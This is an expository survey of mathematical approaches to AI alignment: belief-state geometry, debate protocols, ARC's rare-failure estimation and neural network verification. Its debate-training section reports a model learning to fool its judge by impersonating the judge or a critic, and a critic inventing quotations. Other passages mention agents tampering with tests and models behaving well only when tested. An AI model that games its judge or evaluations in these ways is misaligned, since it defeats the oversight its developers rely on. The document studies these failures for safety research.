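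*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. Three members of the team work at Simplex, and UK AISI's Alignment Project was among the funders. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well. On most of them, the main model eventually predicted about as accurately as an ideal observer who remembered only the last few letters. Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

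Some of that fit is misleading. When the letters in the prompt were independent, or depended only on the letter before, linear maps recovered a surprising amount of the full process's beliefs in three of the four families of process. But for most processes the fit was better on the real sequences, and the size of the improvement correlated with what the theory predicted. Interventions gave stronger evidence. When the researchers wrote a different belief into the last ten positions, the model's prediction shifted towards the one that belief implied, and writing in a random belief did not have this effect. It is still unclear whether the models use any part of the belief beyond what they need to predict the next letter.

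These models had learned from ordinary text, but the prompts were strings of two or three letters. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Google's Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text. Nobody knows the hidden states for such text, so he looked for groups of features whose activity filled out a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. This shape could also arise if each feature covered a different kind of context, so he tested whether a point's position inside the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did.

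Levinson found 13 candidates. Five passed at least one of two versions of the test, while none of his three control groups did. One of the five seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, and Levinson could use it to steer the model's output with some success. However, its steering score of 0.42 was not far above a control group's 0.36. This candidate also failed the test for points in the middle of the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson, whose work Simplex supported, calls the findings preliminary. No one has yet confirmed this geometry in a large model reading natural text.

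### A standard for interpretability

Interpretability researchers often have no correct answer to check their results against. But when a network is trained on a known process, they can calculate what the network ought to represent and test whether their tools find it. Levinson ran his search on a small transformer trained on five known processes. The search identified all five, but with an average $R^2$ of only 0.61, so it is likely to miss or blur much of what a language model represents.

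The toy networks also give a reason to question how some tools define a feature. According to Shai and colleagues, sparse-coding tools rest on the assumption that a network with enough room would give every concept its own direction, at right angles to the rest. In a belief triangle, the directions for the three states are not at right angles, and the angles between them carry information about which contexts lead to similar predictions. A tool that splits the triangle into separate features could miss that information.

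The standard is much harder to apply to a deployed model, because natural language has no known generating process. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can generate any dataset. This makes the theory general, but a researcher who doesn't know the states can't calculate which shape to look for. Even for a board game such as Othello, where the belief corresponds to the position on the board, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress it. The theory does not yet predict what the network would discard.

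Safety researchers would like to know, for instance, whether a model believes it is being tested. Whether it is being tested is a hidden fact about the source of the text, so a belief state could include it. But none of these studies has derived what such a belief should look like inside a model. A researcher looking for it today would probably train a linear classifier on labelled examples, which doesn't require computational mechanics. After training a model to predict text, developers then train it with rewards, so even a complete account of what a predictor has to know would not determine what the finished model will do with that knowledge.

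## Debate protocols for supervising stronger systems

Debate, which comes from complexity theory, requires no access to a network's internals, whereas physicists use their tools to study those internals or how training shapes them. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, and developers reward the system that convinces the judge. This gives each system a reason to expose the other's mistakes, which may let the judge settle questions too hard to answer alone.

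### What a weak judge can check

People can often check an answer they could not have found. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes much less time than solving one. Complexity theorists call a check efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Problems whose solutions have efficient checks form the class NP. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that a judge who only checks finished answers is limited to NP, and that adding an opponent can raise this limit.

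In their game, Alice and Bob take turns making short statements about a question $q$, and the judge then applies an efficient check $H$. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_1$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement $x_3$, and so on until the final check favours her. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of turns. A computer can explore lines of play one at a time using little memory, but the number of lines grows exponentially. In a debate, Alice and Bob play the game, and the judge checks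 the moves and counts the score.

An older theorem achieves the same with one prover and no opponent, but it requires an explicit program for the whole task. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this theorem doesn't carry over to AI safety because it fails for tasks that depend on a black box. Human judgement is a black box, since researchers can consult it but cannot write it down as a program. The debate theorem still holds for such tasks, but it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

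### Finding one false step by halving

Suppose Alice adds up a ledger of 1,024 transactions and reports a final balance £100 too high, because she entered transaction 700 wrongly. Bob has the right balance, and the judge has time to check only one transaction.

Bob asks Alice for her balance after transaction 512. It matches his, so the mistake comes later. Her balance after transaction 768 is £100 too high, so the mistake is in transactions 513 to 768. Her balance after 640 is right, and the one after 704 is wrong. After ten such questions, only transaction 700 is left, and the judge looks it up. If Alice lies about an earlier balance, she creates another false step for Bob to pursue. A ledger of a billion transactions would take only 30 questions.

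Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the prime numbers below some enormous limit. Alice gives the total for the whole range and for half of it, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. To do this, Bob has to know which half is wrong. He can find the error in the ledger by recalculating it, but no known algorithm could count the primes in a reasonable time.

### Obfuscated arguments

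In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had encountered in debates between people about physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither debater could find the flaw, though both knew there was one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example of how a debater can win with a false claim. Take a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She splits the possible factors up to its square root into two halves and says that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factorising the number, and the security of RSA encryption depends on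 that being infeasible. Bob could reach the factor in about 1,024 rounds of halving, but only if he chose the right half every time. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim, and the judge will side with Alice.

Bob can insist that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct one. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong in either case. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but obfuscated arguments can make a lie harder to refute than to tell.

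### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step. Bob reads them all and names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the secret primes example, Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, so she could never finish her argument.

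Their theorem assumes that the argument has polynomial length, that a person could in principle verify it by reading it in full, and that the debaters can predict what people would say about each step. For an argument of $T$ steps, an honest debater then needs time roughly proportional to $T\log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with $T$.

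A further theorem, also formalised in the proof checker Lean, allows for people who disagree. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning, and Alice leaves one out as flawed. She has to predict what share of human raters would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice loses if her prediction was too far off. The honest side wins the debate with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

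The number of human judgements required grows as $K^2$, where $K$ measures how far small shifts in individual judgements can move the final answer. The method saves effort only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, but $K$ can be as large as $T$. Even with $K=1$, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The proof is about how the number of judgements grows, so a practical version could presumably need far fewer.

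### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, brings back the splitting of claims but gives Bob an easier job. Each round has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
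4. She splits that subclaim in turn, until one is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong. Her claim is checked against Bob's estimates in the next round and, at the end, against the human judgement.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can defeat her argument without finding the false subclaim by giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the original claim a 0% chance. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses, it is true nine times out of ten, so she cannot predict the direction of his error and gains nothing on average.

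The theorem requires Alice's argument to be stable, to protect an honest Alice against a Bob who slightly doubts everything. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the main conclusion then changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, however the errors are correlated. The table gives the smallest $\rho$ for three arguments with 99 subclaims each.

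| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of papers must support the claim, and 66 do | 17 | 3.9 |
| A majority of papers must support the claim, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 steps must be correct | 1 | 99 |

In the top row, the worst case is that 17 of the 66 papers, chosen at random, are wrong. Each paper is then wrong with probability 17/66, and the conclusion always changes, so $\rho$ is 66/17.

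If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is $\rho$-stable, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average over $d$ rounds, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's, some strategy of Bob's limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. Alice therefore does best by telling the truth on nearly all questions. Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, except for a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims the factor is already about a billion, so the splits have to be small.

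Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety, because Bob can beat a false argument even if it is unstable. But the protocol also rejects a true claim if Alice has only an unstable argument for it. The protocol still cannot tell a long, delicate, honest argument from an obfuscated one.

The first version of this theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof.

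### Random checks, and a limit on any protocol

The same three researchers and a colleague then found a simpler protocol, which they describe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states which of her subclaims are true. If Bob shows that her argument is more sensitive to errors than the rules allow, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

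Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but the claim is false. At most 49 papers actually support it, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false, and Bob can find one 26% of the time by choosing at random, without knowing where the flaw is. Over $d$ rounds, his chance of catching her is at least $1/\rho^d$, which is 1 in 1,024 for $\rho=4$ and five rounds. Five thousand repeated debates would catch Alice with a probability above 99%, whereas a full search would cover about 9.5 billion subclaims.

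This guarantee holds for each question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can need substantially fewer than $\rho^d$ queries. Supervising less stable arguments with fewer queries will therefore require exploiting some structure in human judgement.

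Chen and colleagues question whether the second AI system is necessary. Debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of which has an incentive to be truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic. They show that a single system can prove a conclusion to a verifier who spot-checks a few of the human answers behind it, provided the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of those answers. However, their method needs an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, which would be hard to write for an open-ended research question.

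### Experiments with human and model judges

Experimenters have mostly used simpler protocols than the theorems require, such as an answer followed by a critique and a verdict. In the 2018 paper, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In later studies, only the debaters could read the passage a question was about. Debate beat consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer without an opponent. Its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so some of the benefit came from debaters supplying evidence.

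Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, and measured on a 100-point scale how well the weaker model recognised right and wrong answers. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the objections, though five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. Leaving out the rebuttals had no measurable effect, which fits poorly with the theory because the PSPACE result depends on many turns.

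*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The judges chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Judge and method | Before | After |
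|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Both of people's gains from debate were statistically significant, and so was GPT-5.2's. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly missed significance. Individual people were still poor judges after a debate, since guessing would score 50%. The debate group had started well below the consultancy group. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

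### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this use at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. When the model trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

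When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic found its own ways to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, but letting the other side reply restored much of the lost accuracy. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly, which suggests that refuting a falsehood was not much easier than telling one in this setting.

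The theorems treat the judge as the standard of truth, apart from random disagreement, so they do not cover a critic that exploits a consistent weakness in the judge, such as a preference for long answers. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judges who are wrong on some questions as an open problem.

### Equilibria that training can reach

The theorems describe what happens at an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. Training may never get there. In a simple game, Alice chooses a number $x$ to make $xy$ large, and Bob chooses $y$ to make it small. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both follow the gradient with step size $s$, then

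$$x\leftarrow x+sy,\qquad y\leftarrow y-sx$$

and each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+s^2$. The players spiral away from the equilibrium, even though each step would improve that player's score if the other stood still.

Resolution calls this the problem of reachable equilibria. The proof for prover-estimator debate doesn't solve it, because it constructs Bob's strategy by a form of gradient descent that needs the true answers at every step. The proof shows that a good Bob exists but gives developers no way to train one. The protocol of Li and colleagues should be easier to train, because a debater's best strategy does not change as the opponent learns, but a network might still never discover that strategy.

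Kenton and colleagues looked for endless cycling by matching each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both debaters improved at first, and after about 40% of training their results were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. But the critic had settled into raising petty objections and rarely conceded when an answer was correct. Training can therefore stabilize without producing the honest play that the theorems describe.

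### How much the mathematics has changed the problem

Debate is probably the clearest case so far of mathematics from other fields changing an alignment problem. In 2018 the worry was simply that people might be unable to judge systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can now describe precisely one way supervision fails, state a condition under which a protocol avoids that failure, and prove the minimum resources any black-box protocol needs. The same failure also affects other schemes that break tasks into parts, so their designers can use the result.

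It is reasonable to doubt how much complexity theory has contributed to debate. The PSPACE theorem was close to a restatement of earlier work, since Chandra and colleagues had already studied computations with alternating "there exists" and "for all" steps in 1981. Irving and colleagues called their own complexity arguments "analogies only". Debates between people, rather than theory, showed that obfuscation was a practical problem. The practical benefits so far have come mostly from adding a critic, which a developer could have tried without knowing any complexity theory.

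The stability condition may also exclude many of the claims that matter most for safety. For example, the claim that a large program contains no hidden backdoor is false if even one part of the program is harmful. Arguing for the claim part by part gives a $\rho$ as large as the number of parts. Overlapping tests might provide a more stable argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exact mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proof. But they don't know which practical questions have stable arguments, and their theorem's usefulness depends on the answer.

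## Heuristic arguments for estimating how a network behaves

Developers need to know how often a model does something like plant a backdoor in code, even when it happens too rarely for any test to catch. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such rates with heuristic arguments based on the network's structure, instead of running the network many times.

### Why sampling misses rare failures

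Suppose a model fails once in a billion requests, and its developer tests it on a million random ones. The developer will almost certainly see no failures and estimate the rate as zero. There is about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and a single one would make the estimate one in a million, a thousand times too high. Measuring the rate to within about 10% would take roughly a hundred failures, and so a hundred billion tests.

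Knowing how the system works can greatly reduce this number. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If each condition holds once in a million times and they are independent, the catastrophe rate is $10^{-18}$. Estimating that rate by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but about three million runs are enough for a rough estimate of the three separate rates. However, this estimate depends heavily on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

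### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians have long made estimates by treating quantities as independent until they notice a connection, then correcting the estimate. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied this practice in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, are a good example. A number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If we treat $x$ and $x+2$ as independent, the expected number of pairs up to $N$ is about

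$$\int_2^N \frac{dx}{(\ln x)^2}$$

For $N$ equal to a billion, this gives 2.59 million pairs. The true number is 3,424,506.

The estimate is too low because the two numbers are related. If $x$ is odd, so is $x+2$, so both are odd half the time instead of a quarter, and we should multiply by 2. Both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 1/3 instead of 4/9, so we multiply by 3/4. Doing this for every prime gives a total factor of about 1.32 and a new estimate of 3,425,308, which is within 0.03% of the truth. But the argument doesn't prove the estimate, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

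We can estimate the average output of a small network in the same way. Let the input $x$ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden unit outputs $h_1=\max(x,0)$, the other outputs $h_2=\max(-x,0)$, and the output unit squares their sum. The average output is

$$E[h_1^2]+E[h_2^2]+2E[h_1h_2]$$

Each hidden unit has a mean of 0.399 and a mean square of 0.5. If the units were independent, the average of $h_1h_2$ would be $0.399^2=0.159$, and the average output would be 1.318. In general, though,

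$$E[h_1h_2]=E[h_1]E[h_2]+\mathrm{Cov}(h_1,h_2)$$

Inspecting the weights shows that the two units are never active together, so their product is always zero and the covariance is −0.159. Adding twice this covariance to the first estimate gives exactly 1, which is correct because the output is $x^2$. In a larger network, nobody can calculate every relationship exactly, so the difficulty is finding the ones that matter.

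### Rare outputs of small transformers

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often small transformers produce a particular rare token on random inputs. The true probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They compared two kinds of method:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token likely and draws them more often than usual. It then gives each one less weight to compensate. An input drawn a million times too often counts as a millionth of an input.
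- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the numbers in its last layers, and extends that distribution to values too rare to observe.

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling works only if its search can find inputs that lead to the rare output. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password, the search will probably fail. Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of the failure, but its estimate depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution where there are no data. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

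### Matching sampling and sometimes beating it

In 2025 ARC adopted a more definite goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator whose average squared error is no larger than that of $N$ random samples, and which takes roughly as long as running the network $N$ times. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which must not be much longer than the weights. Because the explanation could otherwise just contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

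The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of the term, but it roughly means that the estimate never relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, until it received an explanation of why the network outputs 1. This makes sense if a model might behave well only on inputs that look like tests, though it seems perverse for most other purposes.

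*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) introduces cumulant propagation, a method that beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. It extends the covariance correction above. The method describes the values in each layer by their means, their covariances and higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve, then calculates how the next layer changes them. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, although the experiments mostly used ReLU.

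With 256 units per layer, the best versions of the algorithms were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version was worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because the team made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

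The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. The method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. At such low probabilities, sampling with the same amount of computation gives worse estimates than always guessing zero.

Researchers have passed means and variances through networks since at least 1999, and Fischer and colleagues trained small image classifiers with a similar method in 2022. Wu and colleagues extended the method to higher orders and worked out how the error shrinks with width. Their analysis also led to two adjustments, without which the error stopped shrinking. Their work provides a new guarantee and a direct comparison with the simplest alternative, but only for untrained networks.

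ARC has similar methods for other random problems. The methods in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) performed as well as sampling on problems such as estimating the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

ARC had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls as $1/N$ with $N$ samples, so its sum over $N$ grows without limit, like $1+1/2+1/3+\cdots$. The precise conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator's squared errors would always have a finite sum. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports several estimators that achieve this, but also a counterexample to the general conjecture, found by an internal OpenAI model. The weaker conjecture,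 that mechanistic estimators can at least match sampling, is unaffected.

A public contest was a harder test of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC invited entrants to use any method on random networks, and strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling. In the first prize round, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second round, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

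*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), describes an entry that cut the error of one version of ARC's algorithm by 77% at 32 layers but was still about eight times worse than a carefully structured form of sampling. This doesn't refute ARC's conjecture, since better mechanistic methods may exist. But many language models have at least 32 layers, so depth is a serious problem even before training makes a network more complicated.

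### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic estimates go wrong when a network has structure that nobody has noticed. ARC's programme relies on the belief that any large, surprising error has an explanation. Many mathematicians believe something similar about mathematics, a view that Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle".

Neyman proposed a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of $3n$ bits into strings of $3n$ bits without losing information, and in particular those where no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. We would therefore expect about $2^n$ such cases, and the chance of having none is about $e^{-2^n}$. For $n=10$,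 the expected number is 1,024, so a circuit with none almost certainly has some special structure.

The conjecture is that an efficient program can check explanations of this property. The program must accept a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the property, and reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits. It can make mistakes on the other 1%, so an accepted explanation need not be a proof. This makes the conjecture much easier to believe than the claim that every circuit with the property has a short proof, which most complexity theorists would doubt.

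In 2025 John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson suggested replacing the circuits with wide random neural networks, which would bring the conjecture closer to ARC's purpose. ARC still believes the broader principle but has not proved it. Resolution hopes that people from other areas of complexity theory can settle some of the conjectures from this research. But even a proof would only show that explanations exist, and developers would still have to find them.

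### From a random network to a trained one

ARC hopes to build the explanation while the network is being trained, updating it after each step. If this took about as much computation as the training, it would roughly double the total computation. *Competing with sampling* calls that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Nobody can do this yet for a realistic network. Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the high-order relationships between units are small enough to ignore. Training can make a few of them important, and the estimator would need a way to identify them. In 2025 ARC made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. It also suspects that a compressed description of the weights could serve as the explanation, but it has not worked out how.

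The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. It calls continued failure to find good toy examples "a huge red flag".

Another obstacle is that a network's weights might be scrambled. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything useful from its code beyond what it outputs. Analysing weights like this after training would be hopeless, which is one reason ARC wants to follow the network throughout training, while its structure is forming.

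Estimates for deployed models also depend on what users ask. Analyzing a model's weights can't reveal how often people want help with homework, so ARC accepts that it will have to learn this from samples. It considers this safe because nothing has shaped users' requests to look good to the model's developers, as training may have done to the model.

### What developers could do with such estimates

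If the programme worked, developers could train a model to reduce its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe without seeing it cause one. Ordinary training can't do this for a failure too rare to appear in the training examples. The programme's success would be a major advance on bounding rare failures, although the estimate would not strictly be a bound. ARC is aiming for accuracy guarantees that hold on average over the randomness of training, so the estimate for an individual model could still be badly wrong.

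Developers would also need a precise definition of a catastrophe. ARC imagines that a group of AI systems could examine each output, but a more capable model might fool them. Even a perfect estimate of how often they flag an output would then miss the most important failures.

ARC also wants to warn developers when a model gives a good answer for an unusual reason. For example, a coding agent might pass its tests by tampering with them instead of fixing the program. If researchers could explain why the model normally passes, they might notice that the explanation does not apply this time. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The June 2026 overview says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and work on it is mostly on hold.

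Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, with Hilton staying on as vice-president of research. In *returning to arc* (2026), he writes that nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's inner workings how often it solves simple mathematics problems, although anyone can measure this by running the model. He thinks good explanations of a network's behaviour very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

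## Proving properties of neural networks and the systems around them

Formal verification offers the firmest bound on rare failures, because a correct proof holds whenever its assumptions are true, while a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong for an individual model. Some researchers try to prove statements about a network alone, for example that no tiny change to an image alters its label. Others try to prove statements about a larger system that contains a network, such as a power grid with a learned controller. These proofs also require a mathematical model of everything outside the network.

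### Bounding a network's outputs

A verifier starts with a network $f$, a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed inputs and a property $\psi$ of the output. It tries to establish that

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X},\quad \psi(f(x))$$

A neural network verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in a given set that violates the property, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the set, including inputs that no tester would have tried.

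The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, a network might have one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units that each compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$. Its output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. An interval verifier calculates that each unit lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't use the fact that both depend on the same $x$, so its bounds include the case where the first is 1 and the second is 0. It can therefore prove only that the output lies between −1 and 1, not that it stays below 0.2.

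A better verifier keeps each unit between two straight lines in $x$. On this range, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is never above $(x+1)/2$ and never below $x/2$. The output is then at most

$$\frac{x+1}{2}-\frac{x}{2}=\frac12$$

and at least −1/2. This halves the error without removing it.

Splitting the input range at zero removes the overestimate. When $x$ is negative, both units output 0. When $x$ is positive, both output $x$, and the verifier can subtract the two formulas to get exactly 0. A verifier that uses only intervals improves more slowly, because its bounds on the positive half are still −1 to 1. Cutting that half into ten equal pieces narrows the bounds on each piece to ±0.1, which is enough to confirm that the output stays below 0.2.

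The leading verifiers combine these steps by calculating linear bounds, splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeating until they have an answer or run out of time. Bounds can loosen very quickly as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the inner bounds, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

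Splitting also makes the general problem hard. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units has more than $10^{90}$ possible combinations. Good bounds rule out most of them in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Researchers proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so an efficient verifier for all ReLU networks could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester uses this connection to test verifiers. He encodes a logical formula as a small network whose output can reach a certain value only if the formula has a solution.

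### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their neural network verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

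The 94% success rate overstates how mature the field is. Participants vote on which problems enter the main track, and a deliberately simple tool that an organiser entered as a baseline decided 1,551 of them. The winner still fails on some harder problems. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran it on 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers trained to be verifiable, and it failed to answer 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

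The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 problems for this network range from changes to a single pixel to small changes across the whole image. The transformers in the image-robustness benchmark have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The verifier has to show that the label stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. GPU memory is one of the obstacles to verifying larger networks, since the verifier must store extra numbers for each unit as well as the network's weights.

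A verifier can also be wrong because its software has bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The organisers would eventually like every claim that a property holds to come with a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round at every step. In the previous year's contest, some counterexamples broke a property on one kind of hardware but not on another (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

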